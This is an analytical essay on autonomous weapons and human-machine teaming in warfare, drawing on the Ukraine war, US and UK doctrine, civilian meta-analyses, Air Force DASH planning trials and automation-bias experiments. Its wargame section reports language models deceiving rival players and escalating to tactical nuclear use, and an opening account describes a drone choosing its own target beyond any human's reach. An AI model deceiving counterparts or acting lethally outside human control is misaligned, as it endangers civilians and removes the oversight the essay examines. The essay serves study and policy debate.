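The Russian drone that killed three people at a petrol station in July 2026 is hard to reconcile with that consensus. Katola (2026) reports in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* that Ukrainian investigators found a small Nvidia computer with unencrypted object-recognition software in the wreckage. The drone had no radio link, which protected it from jamming but also meant that no pilot could turn it away from the people there.

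### Deciding before contact fails

Opponents of substitution point out that drones can sometimes withstand jamming without being autonomous. A fibre-optic drone unwinds a thin cable behind it, which carries the pilot's commands where jammers cannot reach them. According to *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026), these drones now make up 70% of the drones used by Ukraine's National Guard, up from about 20%. Cables limit range and can break, so they are unsuitable for drones that must fly hundreds of kilometres.

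For longer flights, people can choose the target before launch. Reuters' *On the ground with Ukraine's drone forces targeting Russia's battlefield rear* (2026) describes a Ukrainian crew launching drones in May 2026 at military targets dozens of kilometres away. A soldier had programmed each drone with its target on a laptop. This method suits an ammunition depot better than a truck, which can move after the drone is launched.

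Horowitz compares this with older "fire and forget" missiles. A pilot who believes an enemy radar is ahead launches a radar-seeking missile, which flies some distance, turns on its sensor and destroys the radar it detects. Nobody can intervene after launch, even if the radar is on the roof of a school. He still thinks these missiles are far better than the area bombing of the Second World War, and he places human responsibility in the commander's decision to launch.

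This is a good reply to the demand that someone approve the final second of every attack. It also provides a fair test for a new weapon, by comparing it with the one the commander would otherwise use. Horowitz adds that soldiers have strong incentives to make sure their weapons are reliable because their lives depend on them. Those incentives work best for failures that endanger the soldiers themselves. For example, a unit will quickly notice if a drone misses tanks, but may never learn that one struck a harmless truck.

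How well an early decision replaces a later one depends on the limits it sets. A commander can restrict a weapon to one type of target, in an area free of civilians, and require it to stop searching after ten minutes. The weapon can enforce all three limits without a radio link. But if civilians enter the area during those ten minutes, the weapon could still attack within its limits, even though the commander chose the area because it had no civilians.

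### One person and many weapons

Even with perfect communications, an army may have more weapons than people to control them. Ukraine has fewer soldiers than Russia, and a drone developer in the Ukrainian National Guard told Euromaidan Press that greater autonomy would let one operator control strikes on several targets at once. Russia wants this too, and the Institute for the Study of War reports a Russian defence-industry source's claim that troops have tested in combat an AI system that lets an operator switch between several drones.

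Suppose an attack takes five minutes. An operator who steers throughout can control one drone. If software does the flying and he spends 20 seconds examining and marking each target, he can in principle handle 15 drones (300/20), provided they reach their targets one after another. Most of the gain in scale is therefore available without letting the machine choose targets.

If all 15 drones arrive together, the last must circle for 4 minutes and 40 seconds while the operator deals with the others. Its battery may not last that long, and the target may leave. A commander could add operators, accept the delay, give each target less time or let the software choose. Cutting the time to 5 seconds raises the number of drones one operator can handle to 60, but the operator is then close to approving without judgement. Supporters of substitution can fairly ask what the operator's approval contributes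 at that pace. An equally good answer might be to launch fewer drones near civilians and save large swarms for places where everything in view is a military target.

Targeting headquarters face the same problem, even though no drone is waiting. At a hearing in Washington in September 2026, critics warned that AI may propose targets faster than people can authenticate them (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The shortage of time there is partly a choice, because a headquarters can limit how many proposals it accepts in a day.

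### Fear, fatigue and anger

The arguments so far assume that the person is competent but slow, absent or busy. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argues that people are often bad at following the law of war, and that machines could eventually do better. A robot has no need to protect itself, so it can wait to identify its target before firing, even if waiting leads to its destruction. It does not panic or seek revenge. Arkin also expects it to avoid "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress interpret new information to fit what they already believe, as the crew of the US warship Vincennes did before shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

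Arkin has cited a 2006 US Army survey in which about a tenth of soldiers and marines in Iraq reported mistreating civilians or needlessly damaging their property. Those with high levels of anger were more likely to do so. Arkin argues that anyone who insists on human control must compare machines with these troops, not with an ideal officer. He does not claim that robots would be perfect, and he has favoured a moratorium on autonomous weapons until they can meet that standard.

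He asks for the right comparison, but the survey is weak evidence for autonomous weapons. It covered acts such as kicking a civilian or smashing property during a search, which are little guide to how often soldiers misidentify targets. Distance can also remove some of the fear without removing the person. An operator far behind the front can let a suspicious figure come closer, because the figure can destroy only the drone. Ukrainian operators nearer the front are less protected, since Russian units hunt them. Distance does not reduce fatigue, although shifts and warning software might.

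Freedom from fear also helps only if the machine recognizes targets well enough. CSIS reports that target-recognition software can lock on at up to 2 km in good conditions and can see through some camouflage that deceives people. But an officer in Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces told Euromaidan Press that in battlefield tests, AI-assisted drones regularly missed targets that sharp-eyed pilots spotted, despite training on plenty of footage of Russian tanks. He expected this to improve. A German developer, Merlin Hipp, claimed that his company's model identified Russian targets with over 80% certainty and that its next version would match the best pilots. In his demonstration, the percentage shown above each vehicle was the software's confidence in its label, which does not measure how often the label is correct.

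A machine's mistakes may be less varied than those of soldiers. One exhausted soldier may fire at a shadow while his neighbour holds fire, but a flaw in a recognition program is present in every drone that runs it. Even if machines make fewer errors on average, they could make many at once when the enemy discovers the flaw. That seems a reason to test them under attack and limit how many use the same software, rather than to prefer the soldier in every case.

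### Washington and London reconsider

Both governments have begun to take the argument from speed seriously as a basis for policy. The US targeting doctrine of April 2026 describes future AI that initiates actions while people monitor it, with the person "on the loop". According to Bloomberg, the doctrine adds that the speed of future warfare and rivals' progress in AI may require completely autonomous systems. These statements come from a chapter on the future of targeting, which does not order anyone to field such systems now.

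The doctrine also warns against over-reliance on AI output without human oversight, and an appendix on the history of automation in targeting states that automation does not replace human thinking. Commanders remain responsible for following the law of war. The doctrine calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines on decisions made with AI but does not supply them. Its warning about oversight is hard to apply because, as the doctrine notes, algorithms can analyse intelligence at a scale and speed far beyond human capacity. A human monitor therefore cannot check the analysis by repeating it, and needs samples, alarms or a slower machine.

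A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI technologies do not autonomously select or strike targets. That is hard to reconcile with the Phalanx, which can select and fire on targets automatically, unless "AI" excludes software with fixed rules, as it often does now.

Since 2022, British policy has required "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. The government told the United Nations in 2024 that it had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. The Financial Times reported that by late May 2026 ministers were re-examining the principle that people should always choose the targets, and that some officials wanted human involvement to become optional. Al Carns, then armed forces minister, said that a human must be in the loop but that Britain must be able to remove the human "when required", because its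 adversaries would not care about having one.

Carns said this was consistent with existing policy, and pointed to British missiles that already fly forward, identify targets and strike them. He may be right, since "context-appropriate" could mean that a person approves each target in a town but only the launch at sea. His argument about adversaries is weaker. An enemy's indifference to human control matters militarily only where removing the person gives an advantage, as it clearly does against a fast missile but may not against a parked truck. Jessica Dorsey, a lawyer at Utrecht University, said that no UK commitment explicitly bans removing people from targeting decisions, but that doing so could strain existing legal rules on responsibility and civilian protection.

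Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reports that other NATO countries are having a similar debate. Britain published a Defence Investment Plan in June that reaffirmed its support for drones and AI. *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing*, by the campaign group Drone Wars UK, describes a £100 million taskforce with exemptions from standard financial and procedural controls, and reports that the Ministry of Defence has replaced its AI ethics panel with an expert group. MiGFlug's *The UK’s Drones Won’t Always Ask Permission to Fire* claims that the plan allows at least some weapons to make targeting decisions without a person authorising each strike, but it is an aviation blog post and weak evidence for such a large change.

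### Machines that direct people

Robert Sparrow and Adam Henschke expect machines to direct people in many military teams, which they call "minotaurs". They question an assumption common to both sides of this debate, that machines will take over the fighting while people keep command. Their term reverses the image of the "centaur", a chess term that Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes on autonomous weapons, borrowed for military teams with a human head and a mechanical body.

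Their reason is that AI has advanced faster than robotics. Software can combine data from drones and satellites to rank targets, but robots struggle to carry shells through mud or clear a building. Amazon's warehouses already work this way, with software directing workers to the items they collect. An artillery crew would be a military minotaur if it loaded the gun while a computer chose the targets and aimed.

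A machine can end up in command without anyone appointing it. For example, a soldier's headset might mark a doorway as a threat, based on sensor data she cannot see. If the system is usually right, ignoring it endangers her squad, and her superiors may punish her for it. The system's advice then starts to work like an order. Sparrow and Henschke suspect that Phalanx and C-RAM crews are already parts of minotaurs, because they seldom contradict the machine.

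They think that minotaurs will often beat centaurs, and that commanders who owe their troops protection may therefore have a duty to use minotaurs. They take seriously the objection that a machine cannot respect the people it sends to their deaths or give them reasons. But human generals also use soldiers as a means to an end, and soldiers must often obey without an explanation. The authors admit that something still seems wrong with command by machines. They add that it is hard to justify forbidding machines to command people while allowing autonomous weapons to kill them.

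The war in Ukraine only partly supports Sparrow and Henschke's prediction. According to CSIS, Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi in December 2024 with dozens of ground robots and drones and no infantry. People controlled the machines remotely, so this was closer to a centaur than a minotaur. Ukraine's stated aim is to get its soldiers out of direct combat, whereas a minotaur army would keep them there under a machine's direction. Sparrow and Henschke did make an exception for aircraft in their claim that robot bodies are weak, and drones have since become central to the fighting. Their argument is more persuasive for a headquarters, where a program can rank the day's work for hundreds of people.

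### Escalation at machine speed

A faster weapon may help one side while making both sides less safe. Two rival warships, for example, might have systems that return fire within three seconds. If a false alarm makes one ship shoot, the other will shoot back, and they could exchange ten shots in the half minute the captains need to find out what happened. Each navy had a good reason to remove the delay before firing, but that delay would have given the captains a chance to stop the exchange.

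Scharre compares this danger to the "flash crash" of May 2010, when automated trading helped send American share prices down sharply within minutes. Stock exchanges can halt trading and cancel some transactions. Warring states have no comparable body to halt the fighting, and losses such as a sunk ship can't be reversed.

A mistake in May 2026 shows how an automated attack might start such a crisis. Two Ukrainian drones hit an oil facility in Latvia, a NATO member. Ukraine blamed Russian electronic interference. Western officials told the Financial Times of one theory within the Latvian military that the drones had been heading for a Russian oil facility and locked on to the Latvian one by mistake, possibly because of jamming. If so, software meant to defeat jamming led them to attack a friendly country. Latvia and Ukraine could discuss the strike afterwards, but two hostile states with automatic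 retaliation might not have had time.

The risk depends heavily on what the weapon is allowed to hit. A gun that fires only at incoming missiles harms nobody aboard the other ship, and by protecting its own crew it may give the captain time to investigate before retaliating. A system that automatically attacks the launcher removes that time. The need for speed is therefore a much better reason to automate interception than to automate counterattack, even when the same radar warning would trigger both.

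## Do human-machine teams outperform either alone?

Researchers can test the arguments for dividing a decision between a person and a machine, and for handing it to the machine, by comparing how people alone, the machine alone, and people using the machine score on the same task. They have done this many times with civilian tasks. Armed forces have published much less, and the best-known military trials leave out one of the three scores.

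### A hundred civilian experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of such experiments in a meta-analysis. Under rules set in advance, a paper had to report an original experiment with numerical scores for the person alone, the AI alone and the two together, and enough information to calculate how widely the scores varied. A search for work published between January 2020 and June 2023 found 5,126 papers, of which 74 qualified. These reported 106 experiments, which yielded 370 results because many tested several tools or used several measures of success.

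Vaccaro and colleagues put different measures on one scale using Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, corrected for small samples. If officers' marks on a target-recognition test have a standard deviation of 10 points, a *g* of −0.2 means a drop of 2 points in the average mark.

| Comparison | Average *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
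| Team against person alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Team against the better of person or machine | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, for decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, for creation tasks | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, where the person was better alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the machine was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

AI usually helped people, but the team usually did worse than its better member would have done alone. Teams did better on creation tasks, in which people produce something open-ended such as a text or a picture, than on decision tasks, in which they choose from a fixed set of options. Accepting or rejecting a proposed target is a decision task, while drafting a course of action is probably closer to a creation task, so the results are more encouraging for planning than for approving targets. The difference between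 the two kinds of task is statistically significant, but the gain on creation tasks comes from only 34 results and could be due to chance.

Which partner was stronger mattered more. In one set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, people detected fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, an AI with 73%, and people using the AI with 69%. The same experimenters tested bird identification with the same interface and an equally accurate AI. People alone scored 81%, and people with the AI scored 90%. If the partners made their errors independently, a team that settled every disagreement correctly would have scored about 88% on the reviews and 95% on the birds, which is 14 or 15 points above the better partner in each case. The bird team scored nine points above people alone, while the review team scored four points below the AI. This suggests, as Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize,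 that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule the machine.

This is a problem for the usual military arrangement, in which software recommends and an officer decides. More than 95% of the systems in the meta-analysis also left the final decision to a person. If the hypothesis is right, an officer's final say will improve results while she is better than the software, but will on average worsen them once the software is better than she is. However, machine strength was not randomly assigned across the experiments, so other differences between the tasks may explain part of the pattern.

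The results also varied widely, and about 98% of that variation came from something other than sampling error, so the average of −0.23 is a poor prediction for any particular system. The comparison is also slightly biased against teams. When an experiment measures the human and the machine imprecisely, chance partly determines which one scores higher, so the score the team has to beat tends to be inflated.

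A more serious limitation is that the experiments hardly tested complementarity as a division of tasks. In most decision experiments, the person and the machine each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between the answers. Only three experiments assigned them separate sub-tasks in advance. The average effect in those three was positive (0.22), but far too uncertain to support a conclusion. Neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference to the teams' results, although many designers hope they will help people use recommendations well.

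Most of the experiments also gave every error equal weight, so they could miss the value of a person who prevents rare but very serious mistakes, as Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge.

### The same test with generative AI

The 2024 meta-analysis covered mostly older systems, such as programs that classify images or estimate risks. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, which includes the language models that now draft military plans. The two meta-analyses share almost no studies. By late October 2026, the newer one included 1,955 results from 420 peer-reviewed papers.

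People with generative AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53), but worse than whichever of the person or machine did better alone (*g* = −0.35, confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18). This interval overlaps the earlier one, and excluding eight unusual experiments shrinks the loss to −0.20, so the result does not show that teams are getting worse.

There is much less evidence comparing teams with AI alone than with humans alone. Only 54 of the 451 experiments also measured the AI alone, so nearly nine in ten cannot show whether the team outperformed both the human and the AI. To judge a claim that an AI tool made analysts 30% more accurate, readers also need to know how accurate the tool was on its own.

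The newer data gives some support to dividing the work, since teams performed better relative to their stronger member when people and AI handled different parts of the task. The researchers treat this as a lead for future experiments because they tested many features without correcting for the number of tests, and because studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways. Explanations from the AI were also associated with larger gains over unaided people, unlike in 2024, but this doesn't show whether teams outperformed the AI alone.

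AI agents did nearly all the work of finding papers and extracting numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage and had a model from a different company check further samples. The second model agreed with 90% of the initial screening decisions and 83% of the decisions made after reading the full paper. Some errors must remain, but they are unlikely to explain why the new analysis reached the same result as the earlier one, which was done by hand. A bigger concern is that many of the experiments probably used models well behind those now available, because the new analysis includes only peer-reviewed work and peer review is slow. Stronger models could raise a team's score, but the team would still fall further behind the model working alone if the model's own score rose faster.

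### The Air Force's planning sprints

The US Air Force has run the most detailed public trials of AI planning tools with military staff. It calls them DASH, for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. In each trial, software teams, mostly from private companies, spend about two weeks in Las Vegas building tools for battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons in combat. The battle managers then work through simulated problems.

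| Trial | Task | Comparison | Accuracy that the Air Force published |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Deciding which actions are possible, permissible and desirable against something detected | Crews without tools, then with them | Machine errors "on par with human error" |
| DASH 2, summer 2025 | Choosing a weapon for each target | Crews without tools and crews with them | Software accuracy "on par with human performance" |
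| DASH 3, September 2025 | Drafting courses of action | Software and people | 97% of the best tool's plans viable, 48% of people's |

None of the published accuracy figures covers people using the tools, even though two of the trials were designed to compare crews with and without them.

In DASH 1, American and Canadian battle managers fought a simulated battle with their existing tools, then faced similar scenarios with new software. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) reports that the human-machine team's average decision time fell seven-fold, and that the software produced three times as many valid solutions as the people had. Every crew worked without the software first, so some of the improvement may have come from practice with that kind of problem, though practice alone is unlikely to explain such large effects.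 The Air Force could have separated the effects of practice and the software by giving half the crews the software first.

The accounts of DASH 2 seem to contradict each other. The U.S. Department of War's official account, *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, reports that the software was as accurate as people. Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force representative on the project, told reporters in September 2025 that the software's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that the software produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while the human staff took about 16 minutes to produce three.

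Both statements can be true, because people's plans also fail. Suppose 70% of plans are viable, whoever writes them. The staff's three plans will then include about one bad one and the software's ten will include three, so the commander who receives the software's plans has about three times as many bad ones to find. According to the official account, the figure for one tool was 70%, and a single change to its algorithm would have raised it above 90%. "On par" may also describe an average across several tools, while the general was describing faults he had seen in particular plans.

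Those faults were hard to spot. In the general's example, quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, the software proposed infrared-guided weapons in cloudy weather. An officer reading the plan would find nothing false in it and would have to think of the weather herself. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* calls such errors hallucinations, though the term normally means that a model has invented something, and here the software had left something out. The general blamed the two-week schedule, which left no time to build in checks, and expected later versions to account for such factors.

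The amount of output creates another problem. Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions for roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. A person who spent ten seconds on each would need 50 minutes to look through the options for a single problem. DefenseScoop quotes an official figure of 16-fold faster recommendations, and Breaking Defense calculates 400-fold from the number of plans per second, but both figures measure only how quickly the software wrote plans. A commander also has to wait for somebody to find a plan that works.

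### What 97% against 48% measures

In DASH 3, operators from the United States, Canada and Britain worked with six company teams and one military team on problems that ranged from planning an airstrike to protecting a disabled, drifting navy ship. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the project, says in Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the software produced plans in under a minute and that 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid. People typically took around 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans met that standard.

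This compares the best machine with people, so it does not measure complementary performance. A team using the tool would show complementarity only if it scored above the tool's own 97%, a gain of at most three points. If the team scored 90%, its share of viable plans would be nearly double that of people alone but still lower than the tool's. The published figures do not show whether a team would outperform the tool.

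Picking the best of several tools after the trial also overstates how well the machines performed. If seven equally good tools each wrote viable plans 90% of the time, and judges scored 30 plans from each, the best score would average about 97% by luck alone. Luck of this kind could account for only a few points of the 49-point gap. The Air Force does not seem to have published how many plans it scored, how the other tools did, or whether the judges knew which plans came from software.

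The test conditions also explain part of that gap. Ohlund told Breaking Defense, in *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*, that the organisers deliberately took the operators outside their normal training and put them under stress. Most knew air operations, but the problems also involved other fields, such as electronic warfare. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic weapons. The operators also had to read about 20 pages of new material and then use unclassified stand-ins for the data they knew. Unlike the best software, they forgot or misremembered some of the new material.

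Real wars also bring unfamiliar problems, tired staff and too much to read, which is a good reason to take the human score seriously, at least for inexperienced planners in a crisis. The machine's conditions were less realistic because the winning tool's developers had reformatted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form it could use. In a sense, the 97% was already the score of a human-machine team, with people preparing the data and software writing the plans. In war, somebody would have to repeat that preparation whenever the guidance changed.

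DASH 3 also did not settle whether the tools had overcome the weather problem from DASH 2. The simulation could not fully represent weather, so the organisers introduced closed airfields and delays by hand. Ohlund said his team saw no hallucinations, but a plan can overlook cloud without containing any.

A viable plan can still be mediocre. Ashley Nguyen, an Air Force lieutenant who took part, described some of the software's plans as "about 80% solutions" that gave her crew a starting point. People may be able to turn a workable plan into a good one, but a pass-fail test of viability would not measure that improvement. The Air Force could test for it by asking judges to rank finished plans without knowing who wrote them.

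Drafting courses of action was one of 13 steps the project counts in producing an executable plan. If software carried out every step with 97% reliability, and errors were independent and uncorrected, only 67% of plans would be free of mistakes (0.97¹³). The next trial, in May 2026, linked several steps by joining tools from different companies. One tool identified what the sensors had found, another matched it with available forces, and a third drafted plans. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, a captain says that his team used to need 50 minutes to an hour for one task and could now do five or six such tasks in that time. The Air Force was still analysing the data and gave no accuracy figures. ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*, on a further trial reported in September, describes measurements of operators' workload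 but again no comparison of people alone, software alone and the two together.

The DASH trials are good evidence that software can draft certain plans far faster than people, and that the best tool drafted more viable plans than hurried staff in an unfamiliar exercise. But Ohlund said that no tool in DASH 3 was ready for operational use. It is still unclear whether staff should edit the software's plans, choose among them or leave them alone, though the Air Force may already have the data to answer this.

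### Language models in wargames

Judges cannot mark a decision about whether to start a war the way they can mark a plan to bomb a bridge as viable or not, because experts disagree about the right answer. Researchers therefore use wargames, in which players take the roles of leaders or their advisers in an invented crisis, to compare how people and language models behave. Interest in the method is growing. Losey (2026), in *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames*, reports a senior Air Force official's prediction that AI will transform military wargames in the coming years.

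In an early comparison, *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Max Lamparth and colleagues had teams drawn from 214 national security experts play through a fictional US-China crisis, and gave the same scenario to OpenAI models of the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generations. The models' choices broadly resembled the experts' but differed significantly on particular actions and could be more aggressive. They also depended on which model was used and whether it chose directly or first wrote out a discussion among imaginary players. Those discussions were unrealistically harmonious, and telling a model that its players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change its choices. Real advisers with such different characters would presumably have disagreed, so these models were poor substitutes for a particular commander or staff.

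The models in that study are now several generations old. Kenneth Payne of King's College London used later ones in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. In 95% of the 21 games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. The models tried to deceive each other and reasoned at length about what the opponent believed. They sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none chose to give way. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but much more aggressive in those with a deadline.

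Payne's experiment cannot establish that language models are more willing than people to use nuclear weapons, because no people played the same games. Human players might also escalate in a game that offers increasingly violent options and ends with a winner and a loser. The experiment provides better evidence about the effect of a deadline, because it compared the same model under different rules. The result suggests that a model that seems cautious in testing could give much riskier advice in a real crisis with a deadline.

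Human players are an imperfect guide as well. An expert in a wargame knows that nobody will die if she orders a strike, the game will end that afternoon, and colleagues are watching. She may take risks she would avoid in office, or avoid risks that would make her look reckless. A close match between a model and human players would therefore show only that the model plays the game as experts do, not that it would advise a president well. A mismatch is more informative because it identifies recommendations to examine before any staff relies on the model.

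Both studies also tested people and models separately, so neither shows how a commander's decision would change if she read a language model's advice, argued with her staff and perhaps rejected it. Researchers could give the same crisis to several expert teams and randomly choose which ones may consult a model. Researchers still could not tell which teams decided correctly, but they could see whether the model made teams quicker to escalate and whether teams noticed when its advice changed with a deadline.

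## Do people catch the machine's mistakes?

In nearly all the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues collected in 2024, a person decided whether to use the machine's answer. That person can follow bad advice or reject good advice, and a remedy for one error may make the other more common. Armed forces worry mostly about people following bad advice, a form of automation bias. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to reject a machine's advice in favour of one's own judgement even when the machine is more reliable.

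Carefully checking each recommendation can prevent automation bias that takes the form of errors of commission, in which someone follows wrong advice, but not errors of omission, in which someone misses what the machine did not flag. In the second case there is no recommendation to check. An officer who uses a program to scan footage, for example, would have to search the footage herself, which is the work the army bought the program to save her.

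### Why checking is hard

More accurate software can make its users worse at checking it, because a reviewer who almost never finds a mistake has little reason to keep looking. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with tools that were always highly accurate than with tools whose accuracy varied.

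The reviewer may also lose the ability to check the machine's work. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating an industrial process may expand the problems with its human operator instead of eliminating them. Operators must usually still handle abnormal conditions, but they lose the skill to do so if they seldom run the process by hand. Similarly, an analyst who has spent two years approving labels may no longer recognise a launcher by its shadow, and a recruit who has only ever approved labels may never learn to. The size of this effect is uncertain because there seems to be little published evidence on how quickly military analysts lose such skills.

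Time pressure makes people use automation more. In a missile-planning task that Cummings, Boussemart and colleagues report in *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, participants used the automation significantly more often when time was short, although their overall problem-solving strategies did not change significantly. Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know* warns soldiers of "accept-and-forget thinking", in which leaders who quickly receive information assume that the machine has already checked it. This warning is not a measurement, but it fits the planning result.

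More time would not help a reviewer who sees only what the machine has selected. War on the Rocks (2026) calls this problem the triage trap and distinguishes it from ordinary automation bias, in which a commander sees several plausible targets and gives too much weight to the recommended one. In the triage trap, some of the options never reach her. If a program forwards only the frames that seem to show a launcher, an officer could study them for an hour and still approve the strike, because she never sees the archived frames of men unloading crates. War on the Rocks blames institutions more than software, because doctrine and commanders determine whether people treat judgement as a duty or a delay.

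### Redirecting missiles in flight

An early military experiment concerned the Tomahawk, a long-range American missile. Operators would be able to redirect a new version in flight, and the navy expected to launch up to 128 missiles in one strike. Cummings and Guerlain investigated whether software should recommend which missile to send when a new target appeared, in *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*.

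Engineering students trained for about an hour and a half, and the 64 who passed a quiz each solved two problems on paper. For one problem, the student had a table of the missiles that could reach a new target and the time left to redirect each. For the other, the table also had circles showing an algorithm's rating of how well each missile suited the target. Half the students received intelligence that the algorithm could not take into account and that made its top choice wrong.

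Students decided faster with the circles, whether or not the algorithm was right (*p* < 0.001, meaning chance alone would produce so large a difference less than once in a thousand experiments). The circles did not significantly change overall accuracy (*p* = 0.222). But students who had them were significantly less likely to answer correctly when the algorithm's choice was wrong (*p* = 0.024).

This is limited evidence of automation bias. The students with the wrong recommendation also had an extra piece of intelligence to consider, which may itself have made their problem harder. Cummings and Guerlain acknowledge that their test does not establish the cause. They describe a more useful comparison by Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in which pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft did better with a decision aid than without one when its advice was accurate, but worse than without one when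 its advice was wrong.

In response, Cummings and Guerlain decided that the software in their next prototype would find all the missiles that could reach the target but would not rank them. This gave up some speed to keep the operator's choice independent of the algorithm, at least until they had better evidence.

### Friend or enemy?

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a much larger experiment, with 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country's armed forces or to an adversary. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with partly hidden aircraft and a time limit of seven or ten seconds.

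In most rounds, participants answered, received a recommendation and could then change their answer. The recommendation came from either "an AI algorithm" or "a human analyst", and participants read that this adviser had either undergone extensive testing and training or was still undergoing them. Horowitz and Kahn randomised whether the advice was correct.

How often people changed their answers after AI advice depended on their background in AI, measured by an index of knowledge, familiarity and experience. In the statistical model, people with the least background switched 20% of the time, compared with 25% for those with more and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn's explanation is that people who know nothing about AI distrust it, people who know a little overestimate it, and people who know a lot are more aware of its limits. Switching after AI advice also depended on skill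 at the task. People who got every practice round wrong switched more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who got every round right.

Switching is not necessarily a mistake, and the measure gives the same score to someone who corrects a wrong answer as to someone who abandons a right one. Only 25 participants answered both questions about AI correctly, so the top of the curve is based on few people. A separate result is more relevant to an army because it measures how often people used AI advice correctly. Among people who had done poorly in practice, those with little AI background did so about 50% of the time, compared with nearly 70% for those with the most.

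In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The analysis covered the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's advice.

| | Cadets | Comparable public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
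| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice, as a share of all rounds analysed | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| The same, as a share of rounds with wrong advice (model estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch when AI advice was correct, as a share of all rounds analysed | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public did. Their greater skill at the task may be part of the reason, since the public scored about what they would have got by guessing, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. But the gap remained in model estimates that adjust for practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI. Timing is harder to rule out, because the public took the test in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. Cadets also differ from serving officers, who may have more experience but more work to get through.

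Kahn and colleagues interpret the last row as algorithm aversion and conclude that people reject good advice much more often than they accept bad advice. That row probably exaggerates the problem. The cadets should have received AI advice in about 524 of the easier rounds (236 × 5 × 4/9), and the analysis covers 516, so it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who was right from the start and kept that answer would then count as having rejected good advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't fully separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

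### Rejecting good advice

Rejecting a machine's correct advice can be as deadly as following its mistakes. According to Kahn and colleagues, the crew of the USS Vincennes dismissed their combat system's correct identification of an Iranian airliner as civilian and shot it down.

The largest recent study of military personnel found distrust of AI and no evidence of automation bias. Shereshevsky (2026) describes the study, which he conducted with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*. The *Journal of Conflict Resolution* published the study as *Black Box Warfare* (2026). The researchers built a replica of a real targeting system and used it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants were less willing to approve a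 strike when the information came from the system than when it came from human intelligence officers, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage.

This is important evidence against the assumption that soldiers will approve whatever a computer proposes. But the experiments measured how approval depended on the source of the information, not how well people caught errors. Suppose participants approved 70% of strikes proposed by people and 60% of those proposed by software. They might be too suspicious of the software, too trusting of their colleagues, or right to trust each as much as they did. They might also approve most of the software's wrong recommendations even if they preferred a human source. Shereshevsky urges caution about a single study and asks for research into the conditions that make people rely on AI more or less.

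An experiment also cannot easily reproduce months of work with a tool that is nearly always right, when a reviewer's attention would probably fade most. The same officer might distrust the software's advice on a strike that would destroy an apartment block, but accept its fortieth routine recommendation of the day without much thought.

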